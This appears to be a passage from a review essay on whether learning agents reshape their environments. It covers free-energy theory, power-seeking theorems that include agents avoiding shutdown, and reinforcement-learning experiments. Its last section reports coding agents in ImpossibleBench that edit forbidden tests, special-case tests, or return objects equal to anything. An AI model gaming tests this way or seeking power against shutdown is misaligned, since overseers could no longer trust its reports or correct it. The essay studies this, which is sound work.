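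A well-known objection is that an organism that only wanted to avoid surprise could stay in a dark, empty room. *Active Inference*, a 2026 discussion of the theory, quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who adds that such a life would be a biological dead end. The standard reply, given in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), is that surprise depends on what the organism expects. Most animals expect to be fed and hydrated, so being shut in a dark room would surprise them. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) notes that a bat might feel differently about the room than a human.

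This reply is not quite enough, because hunger is easy to predict. Someone who lies in a dark room will get steadily hungrier and then die, without any surprises. *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark) answers that some predictions about the body are innate and very firmly held. In Sun and Firestone's summary of this answer (*Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*), an organism optimistically predicts a full belly and then eats to make the prediction come true. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) instead argues that an agent that minimises its errors over the long run will explore, because what it learns now reduces its errors later. The paper stresses that this curiosity appears only when the agent considers a sequence of future steps.

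These answers show that the theory does not require anyone to sit in the dark. But they count an organism's needs as predictions, and with suitable predictions the theory can describe an animal that calms its surroundings or one that looks for novelty. In *Testable or bust*, Miłkowski and Litwin (2022) similarly complain that predictive processing, a closely related theory of the brain, has an unrestricted number of adjustable parts. So free energy alone isn't enough to predict whether an agent will reshape its surroundings. We also need to know what the agent wants and how difficult the alternatives are. A program rewarded only for predictability, as in some experiments, has no innate expectation of food that would make it leave a dark room.

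### Do most goals favour control?

We can also predict what agents will do by asking which actions help with nearly any goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists several such means, including staying alive, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. If the thesis is right, we might expect most capable agents to seek control over their surroundings, whatever their final goals.

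Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the first formal theory of this tendency. They define the *power* of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible reward functions:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the highest total reward, discounted by γ per step, that the agent can expect from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. E averages over reward functions, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a power of 1/2, because the agent must take whatever reward it finds there. A state where the agent can choose between two dead ends has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random draws.

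Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over the long run. Suppose such an agent could settle in either of two sets of outcomes, D and D′. If swapping the labels of some states would turn D′ into a part of D, and none of the states involved appears in the agent's other possible outcomes, then for most reward functions settling in D is at least as likely to be optimal as settling in D′. "Most" means that, across all the ways of reassigning any given reward function's rewards among the states, D does strictly better than D′ in at least as many cases as D′ does strictly better than D.

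For example, suppose going left leads to one resting place and going right leads to a choice of two. The three places have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in an unknown order. The best reward is on the left in two of the six possible arrangements and on the right in four, so going right is optimal twice as often.

The same reasoning favours staying on when shutdown would rule out outcomes that staying on leaves open. In the video game Pac-Man, an agent caught by a ghost can reach only one "game over" state, whereas one that survives can reach thousands of other outcomes. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death in Pac-Man, even though most don't resemble the game's usual score.

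This tendency depends on foresight. An agent that values only the next state's reward has no reason to prefer a path that leaves more options open later. This is one argument for short-sighted training as a safeguard. Turner and colleagues also proved a separate result that holds for any degree of patience, but it requires stricter symmetries between the available paths.

An agent can seek power in this sense either by reshaping its surroundings or by leaving them alone. Building a bridge counts if it opens up more possibilities, and so does leaving a vase intact. Turner and colleagues note that an agent in a room with a vase would tend not to break it immediately, since a broken vase cannot be restored. Their theorem does not show that agents with more power will take it from others. They conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they do not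 yet formally understand when this would happen.

Seeking power is not always the best choice for most goals either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a case in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, because reaching the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. Power averages how well an agent could do across goals, so large gains on a few goals can raise it even when the other action is better for most goals.

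The philosopher Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He points out that something may be useful to an agent but not worth the time and effort needed to get it, which is the break-even problem again. Being a billionaire would help many people achieve their goals, but most of them sensibly don't spend their lives trying to become one. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk.

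Gallow imagines a perfectly rational agent whose desires we know nothing about. To represent those desires, he assigns each possible world a random value, drawn independently and with the same expected value. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each world's value multiplied by its probability if the agent performs that act. Between any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. But with three or more acts, if the values follow a bell curve, the agent is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance.

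This happens because averaging over many possible results evens out the good and the bad. The value of an act with only one possible result isn't evened out this way, so the act is more likely than a gamble to be either the best option or the worst. The bias is real but small. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, rather than 33% each.

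He finds two further biases. First, the agent tends to preserve its desires in many simple decisions, because a future self with different desires might choose badly by its present standards. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes this, arguing that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. Second, the agent is biased towards acts that may allow more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait to choose from many others, today's is unlikely to be the one it wants most.

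None of these biases is simply a bias towards control. The bias against leaving things to chance could discourage an agent from building a new technology, since the results may be unpredictable. The bias towards later choices can even favour risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. This bias favours roulette. Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine.

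Part of the disagreement comes from what the agent is allowed to care about. Gallow's agent may care about how it reaches an outcome, so it might dislike interrupting its work to gather resources. He argues that Turner and colleagues, like many others who have studied the thesis formally, leave out such preferences. His approach has a similar weakness, because nobody builds an AI system by drawing its desires at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

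### Ideal agents and trained ones

Turner and colleagues' theorems apply to agents that always find the best policy, and Gallow's apply to agents that always maximise expected utility. Turner and colleagues note that trained policies are rarely optimal in complex environments and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the state. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to these cases but have not proved it.

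Suppose the learner in the bridge example starts out choosing at random, at every step, between building and walking away, and an unfinished bridge collapses as soon as the learner leaves. It will finish all 20 steps about once in a million attempts. Until then, it gets no reward for building, so it may settle for walking around even though the bridge is worth building. An agent that can plan, like the Sokoban player that Bush and colleagues studied, might work out that the bridge is worth building without first completing one by chance.

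Training can also make an agent build too much. An agent trained where bridges last may keep building them where they wash away after a trip or two, whereas an ideal agent that knew this would stop.

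## Do reinforcement learners reshape their environments?

A learner that benefits from a bridge only once it is finished may never discover that bridges are worth building. Discovery is easier when each small change already helps a little. In *Simple Agents Learning to Add Useful Structures to the World*, Stewart and Chandrasekharan gave simulated foragers a task where small changes helped in this way.

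### Marks that save effort

Ten agents live on a grid of 30 by 30 squares whose opposite edges join up. Each agent travels from a home patch to a target patch, which represents a food source, and back. It gets no reward for building, and it loses one point at every step except the one that completes a trip, which scores zero.

At each step, an agent has five options. It can wander at random, move to the most "home-like" nearby square, or move to the most "target-like" one. It can also stand still and make its own square more home-like or more target-like. At first, only the home and the target have these qualities. The marks spread to neighbouring squares and fade with time, like the scent trails of ants. Ants in the usual models leave scent automatically as they walk, but these agents have to stop to make a mark, so marking helps only if it saves more time than it takes.

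The agents used *Q-learning*, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Each agent observed only how home-like and target-like its own square was, whether it had reached the target, and how long ago it last made a mark. It had no other memory and could not plan.

By the end of 1,000 steps, agents that could make marks took about 150 steps per round trip, averaged over 100 runs. In a control experiment, otherwise identical agents that could not make marks took about 300. The marking agents were slightly slower at first, and they spent 58% of their time standing still to mark.

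The control shows that the agents gained from being able to mark, but it is weaker evidence that this gain led them to mark. Two of the five actions make marks, so an agent that chose at random would mark 40% of the time. Chandrasekharan (2005) reran the simulation for a doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Structure*, and recorded the agents' choices as they learned. Marking took up about 40% of their time at first and about a third by the end, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 58% that the thesis also reports. If the lower figure is right, the agents may mainly have learned to follow marks, while making them no more often than chance would produce. They also discounted the future steeply. Each step counted half as much as the one before it, so a step saved ten steps later was worth about a thousandth of a step saved now.

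The evidence is clearer for a version in which the agents' rules evolved. Stewart and Chandrasekharan used a *genetic algorithm*, which copies the more successful sets of rules and alters the copies at random. Over a few hundred generations, the agents improved from 0.07 to 1.9 trips per 100 steps. Chandrasekharan found that these agents marked selectively. On the way to the target, they spent about a tenth of their time marking, and almost all of their marks were home-like, which could guide them back. On the way home, they spent nearly half their time marking and made mostly target-like marks. This pattern would not arise by chance, so selection probably favoured the marking itself.

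Both versions relied on a careful choice of sensors and actions. Stewart and Chandrasekharan had first given the agents more ordinary actions (go forward, turn left, turn right) and planned for sensors that read the squares ahead and to each side, but with this design the agents never learned to make marks. In the final design, agents did not improve significantly through Q-learning if they lost any one of their sensors or could make only one kind of mark. The number of agents also mattered. One or two gathered little food, five did much better, and ten did best, perhaps because a lone agent's marks fade before it can use them. Chandrasekharan found no free riders, since all the agents marked at about the same rate. Unlike the agents in Lee, Flack and Krakauer's model, the foragers that used Q-learning did not compete, since each learned only from its own score.

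In *The Origin of Epistemic Structures and Proto-representations*, the journal version of the work, Chandrasekharan and Stewart tried to get a similar agent to learn to use an internal memory instead of marks on the ground. In principle, a single bit was enough to record whether the agent was heading out or back, but every attempt failed because one mistaken change to the bit made it useless. Occasional mistakes in marking the ground average out, because each mark adds only a little, and only in one place. They then designed an internal memory that also changed gradually and stored information by context, and with this the agent could learn to keep useful traces of where it had been.

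### Trails as memory

If marks can serve as memory, an agent that has them should need less memory of its own. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much less. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees the agent made a particular, different observation earlier. In their example, Alice folds down the corner of a page when she stops reading. She can only see the page folded if she has already seen it unfolded, so she can learn something about her past from the fold without having to remember it.

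Martin and colleagues prove that if an agent's history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be deleted from the history without losing any information about what the agent will observe next. If a page has been folded, for example, the agent doesn't need to remember seeing it unfolded. The theorem is about what an agent needs to store, so it doesn't predict that agents will make artifacts.

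In the experiments, an agent searches a 13-by-13 grid for a hidden goal. Reaching the goal earns one point, and every other step earns nothing. The agent sees a noisy image of the squares around it. The simplest learners estimate the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels, so the number of weights measures their capacity. The researchers first drew the shortest path to the goal on the floor. With the path visible, a learner with 16 weights per action earned more than a learner with 64 did without it.

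This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because without a path no learner of this type with fewer than 256 weights could reach the goal. The other drawings are more informative. With either a randomly drawn path or geometric landmarks that indicated no direction, a learner with 256 weights did at least as well as one with 400 weights and no path. The learners were therefore not just following the path. Distinctive marks of any kind may help by making squares easier to tell apart.

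The experimenters had made all of these marks themselves, but in the last experiment the agent left its own trail, which gradually faded. The researchers ran each size of learner 30 times with the trail and 30 times without. Learners generally earned more reward with the trail, but only the learner with 256 weights showed a statistically significant saving in capacity, which is modest evidence given that several sizes were tested.

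This agent also left a trail wherever it went, whether or not it would have chosen to. In the terms used here, the trail was by-product reshaping, and the agent learned how to use it. Martin and colleagues call the effect unintentional and leave open whether an agent could deliberately create artifacts that help it later. The foragers come closer to doing so, since they had to give up walking time to make their marks.

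### Rewarding predictability

Neither experiment measured whether the agents' surroundings became more predictable. Other researchers have made predictability the reward. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, introduced an algorithm whose name is short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". It keeps a statistical model of the states that the agent has visited since the start of the episode. When the agent enters a new state s, its reward is

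r = log p(s),

where p(s) is the probability that the model assigned to s beforehand. The reward is simply the surprisal with its sign reversed. The algorithm then updates the model with the new state, which makes similar states more probable and therefore more rewarding. The agent also receives the model's current parameters. This lets it learn that an unfamiliar state can be worth entering if it will soon become familiar and stay that way.

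Tetris suits this reward because blocks keep falling whatever the player does. Letting them pile up creates one new arrangement after another, while clearing rows keeps returning the board to a few familiar states. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and did not lose. It did as well as an agent rewarded directly for surviving, although its reward included no term for clearing rows or losing. Agents that sought novelty built ever more varied piles, and their scores got worse.

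In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the agent learned to dodge fireballs thrown by enemies. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it.

In one experiment, enemies chase the agent through a haunted-house maze. It can escape through a series of doors into a room that they cannot enter. The doors are in different places each time, so looking for them brings more surprise at first but much less later. When rewarded only for avoiding surprise, the agent did not explore enough to reach the room. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, it learned to search for the doors despite the early surprise.

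Only some of these agents reshape their environments. The Tetris player changes the board, but the agent in the haunted house moves to a calmer place, and the one in Doom steps out of the way. *SMiRL* opens with a cartoon of a robot building a shelter from the weather, but none of its experiments let an agent build one.

The dark-room objection applies in a static world, where an agent can easily earn the reward by standing still, because it will keep seeing the same thing. To tell which worlds suit the algorithm, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states visited by three agents: one minimising surprise, one seeking novelty and one acting at random. In Tetris, random play was nearly as varied as novelty-seeking play, so the surprise-minimising agent had plenty of disorder to remove. In the Atari game Berzerk, minimising surprise lowered the entropy only a little below that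 of random play, while seeking novelty raised it a lot.

The designer also influences what counts as order. When Berseth and colleagues started the model with a picture of a checkerboard, the Tetris agent arranged its blocks to resemble it. An agent also has no reason to clear up a mess it cannot see, and they add that an agent's behaviour depends strongly on which features of the world its observations include.

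Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built two small environments that show where rewarding an agent for minimising surprise works and where it fails. In the first, butterflies move around at random. An agent that minimises surprise catches them, because their movements keep producing new arrangements. The second is a static maze, where such an agent stands still. An agent that maximises surprise explores the maze and finds the goal, but it leaves the butterflies alone.

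Their solution is an agent that chooses between the two rewards at the start of each episode. It learns to favour the one that moves the entropy of its experience, H, further from that of an agent acting at random:

feedback = |H − H_random| / H_random.

Suppose the random agent's entropy is 10. The feedback is 0.4 whether the adaptive agent lowers its own entropy to 6 or raises it to 14. In the maze, the adaptive agent consistently found the goal, but the pure minimiser did not. The feedback measures control over uncertainty, and in a world with little uncertainty, the easiest way to exert control is to create more. An agent designed to influence its surroundings will therefore not always make them more predictable.

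The surroundings can also be people. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, added the surprise reward to a program that sets electricity prices in an office building. They simulated the office workers, though they had a trial with real ones in mind. Each day, the program announces a price for every hour, and the workers shift their energy use to save money. The program's reward was

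reward for low cost + 0.12 × reward for low surprise,

where the cost is what the building pays for its electricity. Compared with a program rewarded for cost alone, this one made energy use more consistent from day to day. It reached the same performance on cost in about half the training, or roughly 50,000 steps instead of 110,000. The balance was delicate, however. With a weight of 0.25 or more on surprise, the program did worse than the one that ignored it, and with a weight of 0.01 there was no clear benefit.

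Even the program rewarded only for cost made energy use steadier as it learned. This may be because a program tries fewer different prices once it has found good ones, and workers who respond to steadier prices use energy more steadily. This explanation is simpler than a general tendency among learners to reduce uncertainty in their surroundings, and an experimenter looking for such a tendency would have to rule it out.

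In the steadier pattern, the simulated workers moved much of their consumption to just before peak-price hours. This kept the building's bill low but would create a new peak on the grid if many buildings did the same. Arnold and colleagues point out that their reward didn't include this effect, and suggest changing the reward so that the program spreads consumption more evenly.

### Rewarding options

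Is it better to own a corkscrew than not to own one? Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a goal based on having options. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. It is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that the agent could send to its own future sensors by choosing what to do:

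empowerment = max I(A; S).

A is the agent's sequence of actions and S is what it senses afterwards. I is their *mutual information*, the average number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the action sequences. When the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. An agent that can reach eight distinguishable places has 3 bits of empowerment, and an agent that can affect nothing has none. Unlike the power that Turner and colleagues define, empowerment does not depend on how much reward the outcomes might bring.

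In *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge and Polani (2013) tested this in a world of blocks inspired by the video game Minecraft. The world is three blocks wide, three deep and ten high. The agent can climb one block at a time and can pick up, put down or destroy blocks of earth. For each of its 12 possible actions, it estimates how many places it could reach within the following 15 steps, then takes the action with the highest estimate. An exact count would require checking 12¹⁵ (about 15 quadrillion) action sequences, so the agent tries 10,000 at random.

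When earth filled the lower half of the world, the agent had built a rough staircase after about 100 time steps and could reach the upper levels. When earth surrounded it, it dug tunnels. An agent acting at random left the original blocks almost untouched. A fuller study, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), reports that the changes an agent makes suit its body and abilities. For example, the stairs are exactly as high as the agent can climb in one step.

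The agent plans this reshaping, because it predicts the results of its actions before choosing. But it didn't learn to do so. Salge and Polani gave it the rules of the world and the goal of maximising the number of places it could reach. The experiment shows that an agent with this goal will rebuild its surroundings, but not that a learner with some other goal would come to value having options.

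The staircase would still be there for a replacement agent, as a dam is for young beavers. Salge and Polani suggest that a group of agents, each trying to increase its own options, might jointly improve their shared world, like insects building a hive. That seems optimistic in general. *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) simulates evolving populations that could improve or degrade their habitats. The populations sometimes made places uninhabitable for long periods, until the damage faded.

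### Hide-and-seek

A change that helps one agent can hinder another, especially when their rewards are opposed. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders gain one point if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and lose one otherwise, while the seekers score the opposite. Players can carry objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The reward also penalises players for straying too far from the arena, but it has no term for objects.

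The first 40% of each game is a preparation phase in which the seekers can't move and nobody scores. Any work the hiders do during this phase can therefore improve their score only later.

At first, the hiders just ran away. After about 25 million games, they began to push boxes together or against walls and lock them, making shelters the seekers couldn't enter. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to push ramps up to the shelters and jump in. Within another 10 million, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before they built. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies to emerge. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a loose box and ride it to the shelter, using a quirk of the simulated physics that lets a player move a box while standing on it. The hiders then learned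 to lock every box before building.

This sequence is good evidence that the hiders reshaped the arena because doing so earned reward. Each time the seekers found a new way in, the hiders started to lock the objects that were now dangerous to leave loose. The seekers were in effect running the test for learned reshaping described earlier, since they changed which actions earned reward while training went on. It is less clear whether the hiders planned anything. Baker and colleagues describe them as intentionally modifying their environment, but each new habit took millions of games to appear, which is what we would expect if reward had gradually reinforced it. The trained hiders might still plan within a game, as the Sokoban program did, but their habits alone don't show that they do.

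Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the arena to seek out states they had rarely visited. They moved boxes a lot when the researchers defined a state as the boxes' positions, but far less when the definition covered everything the agents could observe. By contrast, the hiders learned to use the boxes without being rewarded specifically for it.

The hiders' success depended on a lot of data and a varied arena. They normally learned from 64,000 short stretches of play at a time, and when Baker and colleagues cut this to 16,000 or fewer, training failed. With less variation between games, fewer strategies emerged, and some hiders just ran away, using boxes as portable shields. The skill was also narrow. When trained agents were given the new task of building a shelter around a fixed cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch and ended up no better,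 so what they had learned in hide-and-seek was not a general inclination to build shelters.

### Worlds that undo the work

A locked box stays where the hiders put it, but many environments change on their own. *Control of Cellular Automata by Moving Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnoli, Sellami and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in worlds that can undo their changes. Each world is a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together by a fixed rule. An agent moves around the grid, counts the ones in the three-by-three block around it, and can flip the cell in the middle. It tries to bring the density of ones to a target. If a flip moves the local count closer to the target by the next step, the agent becomes more likely to make that change when it next sees the same count, and less likely if the count moves further away.

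In a passive world, where cells stay as the agents leave them, the agents learned to write a one when the count was too low and a zero when it was too high, which brought the whole grid close to the target.

Bagnoli and colleagues then changed the rule so that any cell surrounded entirely by zeros flips by itself. Without agents, the density never settles below about 38%. The agents could still reach a target of 60%, which the world can sustain. When the target was zero, they learned nearly all the right responses, but 20 agents on a grid of 100 by 100 cells lowered the density only to about 30%.

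The agents failed completely in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which ones survive or appear only if they have the right number of neighbouring ones. The target was a density of 1% to 3%, which the Game of Life can maintain without help. When the agents applied what they had learned, they always eliminated all the ones. This is partly because when an agent sees only zeros, changing the middle cell has no effect by the next step, so the agent never has a success to learn from.

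Tetris is also an active world, yet the surprise-minimising agent kept it in order. The difference is probably how much of its world each agent can affect. The Tetris player decides where every block lands, while 20 agents can flip at most 20 of 10,000 cells at each step. Disturbances give an agent a reason to reshape its surroundings, but it also needs enough influence to counteract them.

The agents in this study are myopic, since they judge each flip only by the next step. They still reshape their world, because the reward is immediate. Myopic training removes the incentive to make changes that are rewarded later, like the hiders' shelters, but not those that are rewarded at once.

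### What the agents learned and what the reward specified

The experiments differ most in how directly the reward, or the goal that the researchers set, asks for a change in the surroundings.

| Experiment | Reward or goal | Means of changing the world | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers (Stewart and Chandrasekharan) | Short trips | Marks on the ground | Same agents without marks | About 150 steps per trip instead of 300 |
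| Fading trail (Martin and colleagues) | Reaching a goal | A trail left automatically | Same grid without a visible trail | Significant saving in capacity for one size of learner |
| Tetris (Berseth and colleagues) | Predictability | Placing blocks | Agents seeking survival or novelty | Matched the agent rewarded for survival |
| Butterflies and maze (Hugessen and colleagues) | Low or high surprise | Catching butterflies | Each reward used alone | Minimiser caught butterflies but stood still in the maze |
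| Energy prices (Arnold and colleagues) | Low cost and predictability | Prices shown to simulated workers | Reward for low cost alone | Steadier energy use and the same cost after half the training |
| Block world (Salge and Polani) | Number of reachable places | Moving and destroying blocks | Random actions | Stairs and tunnels, without learning |
| Hide-and-seek (Baker and colleagues) | Staying hidden, or seeing hiders | Moving and locking objects | Curiosity-driven agents | Shelters, then locked ramps and boxes |
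| Cellular automata (Bagnoli and colleagues) | A target density | Flipping cells | Passive and active worlds | Success in passive worlds, partial or total failure in active ones |

In five of the eight experiments, the researchers built the tendency into the reward or goal by asking for predictable experiences, more places to go, or a certain density of ones. Most of these agents still had a good deal to learn. The Tetris player, for example, had to discover that clearing rows keeps the board predictable. But because the researchers chose what the agents were trying to achieve, these experiments cannot show that learners generally come to prefer orderly or controllable surroundings.

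The foragers, the trail-leaving agents and the hiders are more relevant, because their rewards concerned only trip time, a hidden goal and who could see whom, respectively. The trail appeared automatically, so only the foragers and the hiders remain as possible examples of learned or evolved reshaping. In both cases, the designers made reshaping possible and fairly easy. Stewart and Chandrasekharan supplied two marking actions and revised the sensors until learning worked. Baker and colleagues supplied boxes, locks and time to build undisturbed. The hiders learned to reshape the arena because it helped them earn their reward, although they were not rewarded for reshaping itself. Selection probably had the same effect on the evolved foragers, but the case is weaker for the foragers that used Q-learning.

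The control removed the foragers' marking actions, so it shows how much marking helped but not why the agents did it. A better test would keep those actions but make the marks vanish immediately. If the agents then learned to stop marking, we could be more confident that they had learned to mark because it helped. Chandrasekharan varied how quickly the marks faded and how much effort they took, but did so to see how much food the agents gathered, not how often they marked.

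These experiments are better evidence that agents reduce effort than that they reduce uncertainty. Marks shortened the foragers' trips, but nobody measured whether the foragers or the hiders made their surroundings more predictable. A shelter probably makes things more predictable for the hiders inside it, but the arena kept changing for both teams as each learned to counter the other's newest strategy.

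We also can't tell from these studies how common reshaping is among reinforcement learners. Researchers who want to study it build worlds where it can help the agents, and they rarely report the designs that failed. Stewart and Chandrasekharan did report theirs. In their first design, the agents that could have halved their journeys by marking the ground never learned to do it.

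## Do today's AI agents alter the systems they work in?

A coding agent changes files as part of its job. It combines a large language model, which generates text, with software that lets the model run commands, edit files and see the results. If a user asks it to fix a bug, repairing the code is the task. In Kirsh's terms, the external actions are the other changes it makes, such as leaving notes for a later session, saving a script to reuse, or editing the tests used to check the fix. The model usually learns nothing from one job to the next, so it has to keep anything it carries over in files.

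### Notes and tools for later work

More than 60,000 open-source projects include a context file, often called AGENTS.md, which describes the project to any agent that works on it. Many agents can write this file themselves on command. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these generated files help by giving four agents 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less-known ones, with and without a file. With the file, the success rate fell by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, differences that could easily be due to chance. The cost of running the agents rose by 20% and 23%, increases that are unlikely to be due to chance. The agents explored and tested more because they followed the instructions in the files. Files written by human developers did better than the generated ones, but not significantly better than no file.

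Notes based on experience look more promising. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) condensed each of 300 past bug-fixing runs into a note of about 270 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes). Each note recorded where the fault was, what caused it, how the agent fixed it and how to check the fix. An agent then attempted 99 other bugs three times each, starting with the note that seemed most relevant. Its runs cost 17% less than runs without notes and took 8.8 minutes on average instead of 11.9. It fixed 27.6% of the bugs instead of 24.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

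The effect of the notes depended heavily on their form. Ordinary summaries and full transcripts did not raise the success rate, even when the researchers supplied the right one, and a full transcript raised the cost by 70%. The notes that helped middling models also made the strongest ones perform worse. The researchers' software wrote the notes, chose one and inserted it, so the study shows that notes can make later work cheaper, but not that agents will decide to write them.

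Agents can do worse when they prepare their own tools before attempting a task. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested this with "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes code. An agent read a task and wrote skills for it, then a fresh session attempted the task with them. Success was 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills, whereas curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), a study of financial tasks, found a small gain from self-written skills in a follow-up experiment. Skills that agents keep, test and correct over many sessions might help more, but neither experiment tried this.

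*Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) compared an agent's original library of helper functions with an improved one on 108 computer tasks. The average number of tool calls hardly changed over all 108 tasks, and on the 11 that both versions completed, it rose from 87.8 to 103.2 with the improved library. Counting only the tasks each version completed, the agent made 7.1% fewer calls with the improved library, but this doesn't show a real reduction because the two versions completed different tasks.

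*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) reports that agents that organised their own records of past conversations used fewer tokens in some settings, but that building and maintaining the records added overhead. Few researchers have measured the break-even point, where the savings cover the overhead. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that no known earlier evaluation gave the increase in success per extra dollar spent on memory.

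Left to themselves, agents often fail to save things they could reuse. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents rewrote near-identical scripts, instead of editing an existing one, in up to 68% of tasks, which accounted for up to 9.6% of the cost. In a different setup with built-in editing tools, this happened in about 21% of tasks. Agents also tend to write new code where the project already has code that does the same job, according to *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026). Showing them the full source of earlier work barely helped. This duplication is by-product reshaping, like the cook's dirty pans. Each duplicate is another place where someone will have to fix the same bug, so the code becomes harder to work on even though each task passes its tests.

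None of these studies measured whether an agent that reorganises a codebase on its own initiative later saves as much effort as it spent. Agents might neglect such work because of how developers train them. If training scores each task separately, an agent gets no reward for a note that helps only in the next session, just as a bridge has no value to a myopic learner. But editing the tests can raise the agent's score on the current task.

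### Changing the test instead of the code

Developers often check an agent's code with *unit tests*, short programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected result. The same tests can supply the reward when a model is trained with reinforcement learning. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that such training can lead a model to unintended solutions that earn a high reward, a problem known as *reward hacking*.

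*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often this happens, using coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. It takes existing tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written description. For example, if the description says a function should return 4, the altered tests might require 5, or both 4 and 5. The agents are told to follow the description and not to modify the tests, but they are able to edit the test files.

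On tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when researchers had changed one expected answer in the tests, and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one changed answer, it cheated 2.9% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the successful cheats into four types. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, gave different answers on successive calls, or returned an object that counts as equal to anything. Only editing the tests changes the agent's surroundings, because the other three methods stay within the code it was asked to write. On the tasks with contradictory tests, Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of all four methods. Two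 models with similar cheating rates can therefore differ a lot in how often they change their surroundings.

A badly specified task explains some of this behaviour. The loosest instructions asked for code that matched the description and passed every test, which was impossible. But when the researchers dropped the request to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the puzzles with contradictory tests. When the researchers instead told the models to stop and report flawed tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest instructions to 1%, and o3's fell to 33%.

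Another innocent explanation is that the agents persisted too long. They had up to ten attempts at each task and received a report of what went wrong after each failure. When Zhong and colleagues let them quit and flag the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the software projects fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore seems to have come from having no acceptable way to give up. Neither explanation fully excuses editing the tests, which the instructions forbade in capital letters.

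It is harder to say whether the edits were learned or planned. Reward may have reinforced them if similar edits had worked in training, but Zhong and colleagues tested finished models and could not see what training had rewarded. When they restored the original tests before scoring, cheating fell, especially by Claude Opus 4.1. But this was partly because edits no longer counted, so it doesn't show that the agents stopped trying. Retraining the model with tests it cannot alter would be a better check. The object that equals anything suggests planning more strongly, because it works only if the agent anticipates how the test will compare answers, but a model could also have learned that trick in training.

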